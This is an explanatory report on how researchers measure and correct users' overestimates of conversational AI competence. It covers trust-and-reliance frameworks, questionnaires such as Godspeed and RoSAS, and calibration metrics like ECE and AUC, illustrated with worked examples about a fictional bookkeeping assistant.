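# Measuring and correcting overestimates of what conversational AI can do

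## What it means to credit an assistant with too much competence

Overattribution of competence is the belief that an assistant will succeed at a task, or at a range of tasks, more often than it does. The assistant may be a chatbot, a voice agent or a robot that talks. Most of the methods for studying such beliefs come from two fields. Human-robot interaction studies how people perceive, use and work with robots and similar agents. Human factors, an older field that grew out of research on cockpits and control rooms, studies how people work with machines in general. Both fields also study the opposite error, in which people underestimate a machine and do by hand what it would have done well. The two errors should be studied together, because lowering every user's opinion of an assistant will correct those who overestimate it but mislead the rest.

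Suppose a small firm gives its bookkeeper, Rosa, a chat assistant called Tally. She asks it when a sales-tax return is due, and it says the 30th. She files on the 29th, but the deadline was the 20th, so the firm pays a fine. Rosa thought Tally usually gets deadlines right, which is a belief about competence. She felt comfortable leaving the matter to Tally with the firm's money at stake, which is trust. She filed by the date it gave her, which is reliance. The fine is the outcome. A researcher can measure each of these separately, but can't safely use one as a measure of the others.

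### From belief to reliance

The standard account of how beliefs, trust and reliance connect comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. Earlier writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to act and a state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Beliefs are the information a person has about the machine. Trust is an attitude, a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, the last step in this sequence.

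People's beliefs about an assistant can come from hearsay as well as from use. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Two people with the same beliefs may still trust an assistant to different degrees, because some people are more inclined to trust than others. This predisposition matters most when the situation is ambiguous.

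Whether trust in a machine leads people to intend to use it depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the machine and, above all, self-confidence. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the machine tended towards manual control. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust and reliance fell further in a city they knew than in one they did not. In another study, experimenters based an automated system's performance on the participants' own behaviour, so that it did exactly as well as they did, yet participants had more confidence in themselves than in the system. Such people rely too little on the machine, though they do not necessarily think it is bad.

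Operators whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all its failures, while operators with several other tasks missed many more. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. One explanation is that they trusted the system too much. Lee and See also suggest that a busy person who checks a reliable machine only now and then may be striking a sensible balance between the effort of checking and the chance of a failure.

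The last step, from intention to action, fails for more mundane reasons, such as too little time or a mistake in setting up the machine. Rosa may trust Tally and intend to ask it, but then guess because a client is on the phone.

People also use AI tools that they say they do not trust. Two in three AI users said this of themselves in *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, an Ipsos poll of Americans. YouGov found that 35 percent of US adults used AI at least weekly, while only 5 percent trusted its information and recommendations "a lot" and 41 percent expressed distrust. Ipsos also found that most people familiar with the technology trusted it to be accurate, and that trust began to fall mainly over privacy, so these figures should not be read as low opinions of AI's competence.

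Interviews suggest some reasons people use AI assistants they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) asked eight graduate students to compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems, some correct and some not. The students trusted teaching assistants more than the AI but consulted them less, for fear of looking foolish. They used the AI heavily despite their doubts because it was available at two in the morning and nobody was watching. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight students' accounts of their own habits cannot show how common this is, but they show that people can use an AI assistant heavily without thinking highly of it.

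*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, measured several dimensions of trust separately, and only trust in the system's competence predicted whether participants relied on it. The effect was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the stance participants had taken before the conversation. Correcting an inflated belief about competence should therefore change behaviour, but only somewhat.

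Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and fail to find the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance and few measured skepticism, so claims that a warning "made users more careful" often rest on behaviour alone. Chat logs do not fill this gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they record what a user types next but show little of the user's private beliefs or later decisions.

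### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whether trust is too high depends on what the machine can do, and Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in several ways. Suppose that Tally is right 99 times in 100 on invoice totals, 81 times on tax rules and 60 times on deadlines. Three people in the office estimate how many answers in 100 it will get right on each task. These estimates are beliefs rather than trust, but they can stand in for trust here because they are on the same scale as accuracy.

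| Task | Tally's correct answers in 100 | Rosa expects | Ben expects | Ines expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice totals | 99 | 80 | 82 | 69 |
| Tax rules | 81 | 80 | 80 | 51 |
| Filing deadlines | 60 | 80 | 78 | 30 |

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. If Rosa asks equally often about each task, Tally's average is 80, and her expectation of 80 is right overall. But she overestimates it by 20 points on deadlines, where the firm gets fined, and underestimates it by 19 on totals. An expectation that is right on average can therefore hide an overestimate on a particular task.

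Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Ben ranks the three tasks correctly, but his resolution is poor because his expectations span only 4 points while Tally's accuracy spans 39. Ines's expectations are about thirty points too low on every task, so her calibration is bad, but they fall from task to task by exactly as much as Tally's accuracy does. She therefore knows much better than Ben which answers to worry about most.

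Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions of a machine, and low functional specificity when it reflects the system as a whole, as Rosa's single figure does. People can distinguish between functions. In the plant-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. How much people make this distinction depends partly on the information they see, and Rosa sees one text box in Tally, whereas plant operators see separate controllers.

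Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time and circumstances. Suppose the tax rules change in January and Tally's accuracy on them drops to 55 until its maker updates it. A person whose trust has high temporal specificity expects less of Tally in January and more again after the update. Someone whose trust reflects only the long run keeps expecting 81. People's trust tends to lag behind such changes. In a time-series analysis of operators running a simulated plant, a fault's effect on trust was largest immediately and then decayed exponentially. The resulting equation accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in the operators' reliance.

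### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 human factors paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance *misuse* and the neglect or underuse of a machine *disuse*. Misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition was. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefits.

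Writers on AI now mostly use the terms *overreliance* and *underreliance*. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling or attitude. People may over-rely on AI because they trust it too much, but also because they are tired or short of time.

Parasuraman and Riley used another term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. A bad result with a machine can therefore start with their decisions rather than the user's.

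### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Suppose an assistant called Tally correctly answers 90 percent of questions of some kind, and Rosa, who would get 70 percent right on her own, expects exactly that accuracy. If she can't tell Tally's good answers from its bad ones, and checking isn't worth the effort, her best policy is to follow every answer. She will then be wrong about one time in ten, even though her estimate of Tally is correct. Over ten independent questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Her manager, who thinks Tally never errs, follows the same answers and makes the same mistakes. Because they act alike and get the same results, someone would have to ask them how accurate they expected Tally to be to find out that only the manager overestimates it.

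Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw the corresponding distinction for reliance. Under an outcome-graded definition, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. They object that nobody can apply this definition until the outcome is known, and that it would make seeing the best doctor in the world inappropriate if the treatment happened to fail. It can also classify identical decisions differently. If two loan applicants have the same file and get the same prediction from the AI, but one repays and the other defaults, the lender's reliance on the prediction was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time and unsure of the answer should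 therefore follow an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a different definition, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Under that definition, a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying. The ability to spot errors is well worth measuring, and Fok and Weld themselves note that deferring to an AI on past performance alone can never make the person and the AI together perform better than the AI alone. But a person may miss an error without underestimating how often the assistant makes them, so the strategy-graded definition is the better guide to whether someone credits an assistant with too much competence.

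*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned wrong information from the airline's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to its reply, a traveller who had already flown could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the same website stating that bereavement fares were not available after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced fare within days, but did not get the refund. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

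Air Canada argued that the correct information was available on the linked page. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found the customer's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

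Moffatt held a false belief about one answer, acted on it and lost money, and the tribunal found nothing unreasonable in Moffatt's conduct. The decision doesn't settle whether Moffatt overestimated the chatbot in general. That would require knowing how often Moffatt expected the chatbot to be right and how often it was, and the tribunal needed neither figure. The airline did not even disclose what kind of chatbot it was. If one of Parasuraman and Riley's terms fits, it is probably abuse, since the airline had in effect left its customers to check the chatbot's answers without telling them they needed to.

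### Why language-model assistants are a hard case

Most of these concepts come from work on machines with a narrow job. An operator could learn in a few weeks what a pump controller did well. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, responds to almost any request with text. The same assistant may draft a letter, debug a program and comment on a rash, with uneven success. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this generality can foster "an illusion of universal competence." It also makes good functional specificity more work for users, who now need a separate expectation for each of many kinds of request.

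The wording of an answer does little to show whether it is correct. Blanchard and colleagues note that fabricated answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones, so Tally's wrong deadline reads just like a right one. Many answers are also partly correct, or concern matters with no agreed standard, such as personal advice. For these, it is hard to say how accurate the assistant is, let alone whether someone has overestimated it.

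The assistant's maker can also replace the model behind the same name and text box, and what the user learned about the old one may no longer hold. Lee and See observed that people who distrust a machine tend not to use it, and so learn little about what it can do. If an update raised Tally's accuracy on deadlines from 60 percent to 95 percent, Rosa, who remembers the fine, might keep looking up deadlines by hand for years.

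## Questionnaires for perceived intelligence and trust

Most researchers use rating scales to measure what people think of an assistant. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,464 papers from two human-robot interaction conferences. Of these, 889 used rating scales, and 815 of the 889 used unvalidated custom scales. Results from such scales are hard to compare because each team asks slightly different questions. A few established questionnaires avoid this problem, but their definitions of competence differ, and some of the qualities they measure have little to do with getting answers right.

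### How the Godspeed questionnaire works

Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaire in 2009 to measure how people perceive robots. It has five parts: anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Perceived intelligence is a person's rating of an agent's cognitive ability, and Godspeed measures it with five pairs of adjectives.

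This format is called a semantic differential. Each row has two opposed words at its ends and the numbers 1 to 5 between them, and the person marks the number closest to their impression. (In the more familiar Likert format, people mark how far they agree with a statement or how well a single word fits.) Suppose Rosa, the bookkeeper who relied on Tally for her filing deadline, fills in the five rows.

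| 1 means | Rosa's mark | 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | 5 | Competent |
| Ignorant | 5 | Knowledgeable |
| Irresponsible | 4 | Responsible |
| Unintelligent | 4 | Intelligent |
| Foolish | 3 | Sensible |

Researchers normally weight the items equally, so her score is the mean of the five marks, 21 divided by 5, or 4.2. All five pairs have the favorable word on the right. When a pair is reversed, as calm/agitated is in some versions of the perceived-safety part, the researcher subtracts the mark from 6 before averaging.

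Tusseyeva, Sandygulova and Rubagotti (2024), in *Perceived Intelligence in Human–Robot Interaction*, trace the items to Warner and Sugarman's older scale for evaluating intellect. They reviewed 25 studies of how perceived intelligence changes with exposure to a robot, and 14 of them used Godspeed.

### Reliability, factor structure and validity

A measure is reliable if it yields similar results under similar conditions. The kind of reliability researchers report most often is internal consistency, which is how well the items of a scale correlate with each other. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. The standardised alpha of a scale with k items and an average correlation of r between them is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Five items with an average correlation of 0.7 therefore give an alpha of 3.5 / 3.8, or about 0.92.

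Tusseyeva and colleagues describe the internal reliability of Godspeed's perceived-intelligence items as high overall, and *Reflecting the Self*, a study of how older adults evaluated assistive robots, found an alpha of 0.92 for a seven-point version. But alpha rises with the number of items (ten items reach 0.92 with an average correlation between items of only 0.53), and a high alpha does not show that the items measure perceived intelligence. If one user likes Tally and marks every item 4 or 5, and another is annoyed with it and marks every item 2, alpha will be high even if neither was thinking about intelligence.

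Factor analysis partly addresses this problem by finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together and treating each group as reflecting one underlying factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groups from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping that researchers chose in advance, preferably on new participants. If Godspeed measures five different things, its items should form five groups.

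The questionnaire's parts measure separate concepts only to some extent. Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, describe a factor analysis with 215 participants in which several anthropomorphism items loaded more strongly on the animacy factor, and vice versa. These two parts share the word pair artificial/lifelike, so some of their overlap is by design. The perceived-intelligence items mostly loaded on a separate factor, as did the likeability items. Tusseyeva and colleagues cite a less favourable analysis, in which ratings of anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence correlated so closely that it seemed inappropriate to treat them as distinct concepts. The two findings are compatible, because items can form separate factors that are still strongly correlated. Someone who redesigns an assistant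 to be friendlier may therefore also raise its perceived intelligence, and should measure likeability as well.

Validity is the degree to which a scale measures what it is meant to measure. Godspeed's validity is its main weakness for studying overattribution, because *irresponsible/responsible* isn't about ability. An assistant that is often wrong but always tells people to check with an accountant could fairly get a 5. Suppose Tally's maker adds such a warning, and Rosa's mark for *responsible* rises from 2 to 5 while her marks for *competent*, *knowledgeable* and *intelligent* each fall by one point. Her mean stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that the warning had no effect, even though it lowered her marks on all three ability items.

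In *Measuring the Perceived Social Intelligence of Robots*, Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues (2020) showed 296 American adults five videos of robots and had them rate each robot on Godspeed and on 20 new scales of social intelligence. Godspeed ratings were more closely related to whether a robot seemed friendly, caring and trustworthy than to whether it seemed able to recognise and predict what people do, think and feel. Overall Godspeed ratings thus seem to depend a good deal on a robot's manner, which is another reason for caution.

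Critics of the Godspeed scale can also cite its very low rating in the HRI Scale Database, which Saad and colleagues built to help researchers choose between questionnaires. Raters check each scale's original paper against 13 criteria and convert the points to a percentage. The database's *Godspeed scale* page lists a rating of 23 percent, which would be three points, but four criteria are ticked on the same page, which would be 31 percent. Those four are that the paper defines its construct, has items that capture it, lists the final items and reports reliability.

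Neither figure measures how well Godspeed works. The HRI Scale Database's *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?* explains that a missing point means the paper under review did not do an analysis or did not report it. The raters judge each paper separately, so a later factor analysis by other people does not raise Godspeed's score. Saad and colleagues advise against choosing a scale by its rating alone.

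The best argument for keeping Godspeed is that a team using the questionnaire's five items, rather than its own questions, can compare its results with more than a decade of work on robots. This works only if the team keeps the original wording and range, since a 5.1 on a seven-point version cannot be compared directly with a 4.2 out of 5. Reporting the score for each word pair as well as the mean would preserve the comparison and reveal cases like Rosa's.

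### Competence in other questionnaires

In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which Carpinella and colleagues published in 2017, people rate how closely single words fit instead of rating between paired adjectives. This avoids pairs such as machinelike/humanlike that are not clearly opposites. The 18 words are grouped into warmth, competence and discomfort. The competence words are *capable*, *responsive*, *interactive*, *reliable*, *competent* and *knowledgeable*.

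Two of these words, "responsive" and "interactive", are a poor fit here because they also describe a chatbot that instantly gives the wrong deadline. Godspeed has both words too but counts them towards animacy, so the same impression of Tally would raise its animacy score on Godspeed and its competence score on RoSAS. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) page gives RoSAS 85 percent, far more than Godspeed. Yet one of the two points RoSAS missed was for items that capture the construct as the authors defined it, a point Godspeed received. Saad and colleagues report that their raters disagreed most often over criteria of this kind, which require a judgment about meaning.

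The original prompt also asks how closely the words are associated with "the category robots", but a study of one assistant needs people to rate that assistant. Carpinella and colleagues validated the scale mainly with pictures. Scheunemann and colleagues tried it with a real robot, a small rolling ball that 36 people could nudge with a wand. Each person interacted with the robot while it behaved in three slightly different ways, rated each behavior on both RoSAS and Godspeed, and then chose the one they would most like to interact with again. Warmth and competence predicted these choices better than any other part of either questionnaire. Competence ratings therefore reflect something that matters to people, but the experiment could not show whether they reflect ability, because the robot had no task to get right or wrong.

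Neither questionnaire was made for conversation. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) introduces one for voice assistants without a body. A partner model is what a speaker believes about their conversation partner's ability to communicate. Researchers had previously inferred these beliefs from people's language, such as how readily they adopted a machine's words, but the results were inconsistent. Doyle and colleagues had 390 people respond to 51 candidate items, reduced these to 23, and settled on 18 pairs of adjectives after confirmatory factor analyses with 117 and 254 people.

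Nine of the pairs measure competence and dependability, and most of these are close to what a study of overattribution needs: *competent/incompetent*, *reliable/uncertain*, *precise/vague*, *consistent/inconsistent*, *expert/amateur*. Another six measure human-likeness and three measure flexibility. Scoring these separately is useful with language models because a user can find an assistant very human-like and flexible without thinking it accurate. As the team had predicted, scores did not correlate with people's general tendency to anthropomorphise. Scores were also fairly stable when the same people answered again after 12 weeks and after a further four. This is test-retest reliability, which alpha does not measure. The HRI Scale Database rates the questionnaire at 77 percent in one place and 69 percent in another, so the rating is not worth quoting.

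*The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest of these instruments. The team developed it with more than 100 researchers after finding that 81 studies of virtual agents had used 89 different questionnaires, most of which appeared in only one paper. The questionnaire covers 19 constructs, including an agent's coherence and the user's trust. People rate statements such as "I can rely on Tally" from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree), and researchers reverse the sign of scores for negatively worded statements before averaging. A parallel wording ("The user can rely on...") lets people rate an interaction they have only watched.

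The long version has 90 statements, about four for each construct or dimension, and the short version has 24, one for each. Fitrianie and colleagues recommend the short version for a general profile of an agent and the long one for any construct that is the focus of a study. They left particular tasks and functions out of the statements so that the questionnaire would suit any agent. This makes it useful for comparing a chatbot with a robot, but Rosa can't use it to record that she trusts Tally with invoice totals more than with deadlines.

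To test a remedy for overestimates, researchers need to know how much a questionnaire score can vary by chance (measurement error) and whether it changes when people's beliefs change (responsiveness). In *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence for 27 questionnaires about social and domestic robots, including RoSAS, and found that no one had evaluated either property for any of them. Fitrianie and colleagues chose not to examine responsiveness, which they considered less important outside health care. If a warning lowers an assistant's mean rating by 0.2, researchers can use a significance test to show that the difference is unlikely to be chance, but they usually have no published figure for how large a difference must be to matter.

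### Scales for trust

Trust is closer to reliance than perceived intelligence is, but the most cited trust questionnaire has several faults. It is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, also known as the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) summarises these faults. The checklist tends to produce overly positive responses, which in a study of overtrust biases scores towards the result the researcher is looking for. Its items form two factors, trust and distrust, although its creators proposed one. Some of its wording is also too general for an assistant. For example, few people who have just read an AI's advice about a rash could judge whether "the system behaves in an underhanded manner."

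Many trust scales draw on Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people in organisations, which has three dimensions: ability, integrity and benevolence. Rosa might believe that Tally usually gets dates right (ability), that it admits when it doesn't know (integrity), and that its maker hasn't built it to steer her towards a paid filing service (benevolence). Only the first belief is about competence. If she thought Tally was honest and well-meaning but poor at dates, her total trust score could still be high.

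The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Malle and Ullman, similarly separates performance trust from moral trust in its 16-item first version, according to the HRI Scale Database. The 20-item second version has five dimensions, which are reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Reliable and competent are the ones to use for overattribution. The database rates the first version at 62 percent and the second at 23 percent. Given how the ratings work, the lower rating means that the second paper reported fewer tests, and it doesn't establish that the newer scale is worse.

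*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used the 11-item Trust in AI Scale to test whether people distinguish an AI's ability from its integrity and benevolence. In a three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966. A common criterion for treating two factors as distinct is that each is more closely related to its own items than to the other factor. Benevolence and integrity did not meet it, since the figures for their own items were only 0.814 and 0.899. The study therefore merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust", with alphas of 0.94 and 0.95. At least on this scale, then, two factors were enough, and ability was one of them. This fits the finding of *Personalized to Persuade*, described earlier, that only trust in competence predicted reliance. A study that reports a single trust score loses the separate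 measure of trust in competence, which bears most directly on perceived ability and reliance.

### Scales validated for language models

A questionnaire that works for factory robots or autopilots may not work for a chatbot. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues piloted a validated 12-item trust scale with 122 Americans for a study of AI chatbots. Its reliability was adequate, but the data supported three factors instead of the original four. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, so the result doesn't prove that the scale fails, but it is a reason to check the factors again in each new setting. Since 2025, several teams have developed scales specifically for language models.

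De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, tested their trust questionnaire on 1,000 Americans, 521 of whom had used a language model. They kept six of the eight items and grouped them into two factors, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". The second name is misleading here because this report uses "reliance" to mean following advice, while the items record only what people say about themselves. The two factors also correlated at 0.94 in the confirmatory analysis, so they probably measure nearly the same thing.

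A bigger problem for studying competence is that De Duro and colleagues dropped the only item that directly addressed accuracy: "LLMs perform the tasks mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations." They removed it because it loaded about equally on both factors, and they argue that the remaining reliance items carry the same information. But their own check for redundant items had found none. The remaining reliance items concern using language models at work, trusting them more than other people, and keeping the last word for oneself. Oddly, agreeing that "the last word is always mine" raises a person's trust score. The scale may measure people's attachment to these tools, but it is a poor measure of how accurate they think the tools are.

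In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 British users about the language model they used most. Their eight items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. The items formed a single factor with an alpha of 0.90, so an overall score is statistically defensible. But someone who believes every answer and worries about privacy could get the same total as someone with the opposite views. The team allows researchers to report items individually, and the truthfulness item is the most relevant to overattribution.

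Kopka and colleagues measured something narrower, trust in one piece of health advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate candidate questionnaire items and had ten experts and 30 lay people assess them. Then 385 people in Britain each read one of 27 real patient cases and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They saw an AI's advice on the case, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. The final ten items form two factors, trust and distrust, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.93, and a four-item version correlates with the full scale at 0.96. Whether people relied on the advice was more strongly associated with their scores on this questionnaire than with their scores on general trust scales.

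This is good evidence that the scale measures trust in a particular answer. The scale is less useful for measuring how competent people think an assistant is across many answers. Kopka and colleagues criticize most existing scales for claiming to measure trust when they measure perceived trustworthiness (beliefs about a system's properties). That is often an advantage in a study of overattribution, which needs to measure beliefs about what the system can do.

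### Why a rating cannot show an overestimate

Even a perfectly reliable and valid score for perceived competence would not show whether someone overestimates an assistant. Rosa's score for Tally was 4.2 out of 5, and Tally gives 80 correct answers in 100 across the firm's three tasks. Dividing 4.2 by 5 gives 84 percent, which would mean that she overestimates Tally by four percentage points. But the scale begins at 1, so her score is also 3.2 steps along a range of 4, or 80 percent, which would mean that her opinion is exactly right. There is no basis in the questionnaire for choosing either conversion, because the top of its scale means *competent* or *intelligent*, not *correct every time*.

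People also use the rating scale differently, so two people with the same expectations can give different ratings. Rosa and a colleague might both expect Tally to answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but Rosa might mark 5 because Tally is better than the last chatbot she tried, while her colleague marks 3 because it is worse than an accountant.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes an older questionnaire by Schaefer in which people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will meet various criteria. These estimates can at least be compared with a success rate, but only if the criterion is specific enough to test, such as giving the correct filing deadline, and someone has counted how often the assistant meets it.

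Ratings remain useful for comparing designs. Suppose a team randomly assigns people to two interfaces for the same assistant, with equally accurate answers, and the mean ratings are 4.2 and 3.6. The team can conclude that the first interface makes the assistant seem more competent. If the ratings reflect different expectations of accuracy, at least one group must also be wrong on average. But the team can't tell from the ratings which group is wrong, or in which direction. The people who gave 4.2 may overestimate the assistant, or they may be about right and the others too pessimistic, or both groups may expect too little of it. Similarly, if a warning lowers the mean from 4.2 to 3.6, it may have corrected an overestimate, or it may have made people underestimate an assistant they had judged correctly.

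## Comparing what users expect with how often the assistant is right

Researchers can measure an overestimate directly by asking for beliefs on the same scale as accuracy. A user reads a question and the assistant's answer, then states their confidence, which is the probability from 0 to 100 percent that the answer is correct. After many answers, the researcher compares the user's average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment on ways to signal a chatbot's accuracy, used accuracy ratings from 1 to 5, which do not allow this comparison.

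Some researchers ask users how confident they are before showing them the answer, which measures something slightly different. Rosa, the bookkeeper, might expect her assistant Tally to get 80 percent of filing deadlines right. Once she has read an answer, she might raise that to 95 percent because it names the correct form, or lower it to 5 percent because she remembers paying a fine over the same date. Her confidence then depends on her opinion of Tally, how convincing the answer is, and what she already knows.

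An answer can also be right for the wrong reasons. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) asked each model for separate probabilities that its answer, facts and reasoning were correct. Researchers could ask users to estimate the same three probabilities for the assistant's answers.

### Signed overestimation, ECE and AUC

Suppose Tally answers ten tax questions, six of them correctly, and three people estimate the chance that each answer is correct. Carl estimates 90 percent for every answer, and Dana estimates 60 percent. Lewis estimates 90 percent for six answers, five of which are correct, and 30 percent for the other four, one of which is correct.

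Signed overestimation is the simplest measure:

signed overestimation = mean confidence − accuracy

Carl's overestimate is 90 − 60, or 30 points, and Dana's is zero. Lewis's mean confidence is 66 percent, so he overestimates Tally by 6 points. A negative result means an underestimate. Some studies subtract in the opposite order. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which had people predict their own test scores, a positive figure means they scored higher than they predicted.

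Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and conf_b and acc_b are the mean confidence and the accuracy in that bin. All of Carl's answers fall into one bin, so his ECE is |0.90 − 0.60|, or 0.30. Dana's is zero. Lewis's answers fall into two bins. The six answers he rated at 90 percent have an accuracy of 0.83 and add 0.6 × 0.067, or 0.04. The four he rated at 30 percent have an accuracy of 0.25 and add 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02, so his ECE is 0.06.

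AUC, short for area under the curve, measures discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = (W + T/2) / (C × I)

C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so C × I is the number of pairs that contain one of each. W is the number of pairs in which the correct answer got higher confidence, and T is the number of ties. With six correct and four incorrect answers there are 24 pairs. Lewis ranks 15 of them correctly, ties 8 and gets one backwards, so his AUC is 19/24, or 0.79. Carl and Dana tie all 24 pairs and get 0.5, the same as someone who assigns confidence at random.

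| User | Confidence in the ten answers | Signed overestimation | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 90% for all | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Dana | 60% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lewis | 90% for six, 30% for four | 6 points | 0.06 | 0.79 |

### What each number misses

Dana scores perfectly on signed overestimation and ECE, but she doesn't know which four answers are wrong. Lewis scores slightly worse on both, but he is the only one of the three who would know which answers to check.

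AUC depends only on the order of a user's confidence ratings. If Lewis had said 99 percent instead of 90 and 98 percent instead of 30, his AUC would still be 0.79, but he would overestimate Tally's accuracy by almost 39 points.

ECE is the same for overestimates and underestimates of equal size. A user who gave every answer a 30 percent chance of being correct would have an ECE of 0.30, the same as Carl, while underestimating Tally by 30 points. Signed overestimation shows the direction of the error, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A user who gave 100 percent to five answers and 20 percent to the other five, with three correct in each group, would have a signed overestimation of zero and an ECE of 0.40.

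Both measures can miss errors that vary by task. Rosa expects Tally to be right 80 percent of the time on every task, which matches its average but is 20 points too high for deadlines. All her answers fall into one bin, so her signed overestimation and ECE are both zero. The error shows up only when the measures are calculated separately for each task.

Small samples cause other problems. Suppose a perfectly calibrated user rates only one answer at 75 percent confidence. The gap in that bin is 25 points if the answer is right and 75 points if it is wrong, so it averages 37.5 points despite the user's perfect calibration. Researchers can fill the bins by pooling answers from many users, but then one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Signed overestimation doesn't need bins, but ten answers are still too few to show how accurate an assistant is in general. An assistant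 that is right 80 percent of the time will get six or fewer out of ten right about 12 percent of the time.

AUC can't be calculated when every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* used a six-item test and had to leave out 64 of the 146 people in one group for this reason. The problem is more common with accurate assistants. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time will answer ten questions without error about 60 percent of the time.

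### People's confidence and the models' own confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used ECE and AUC to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In their two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o-mini.

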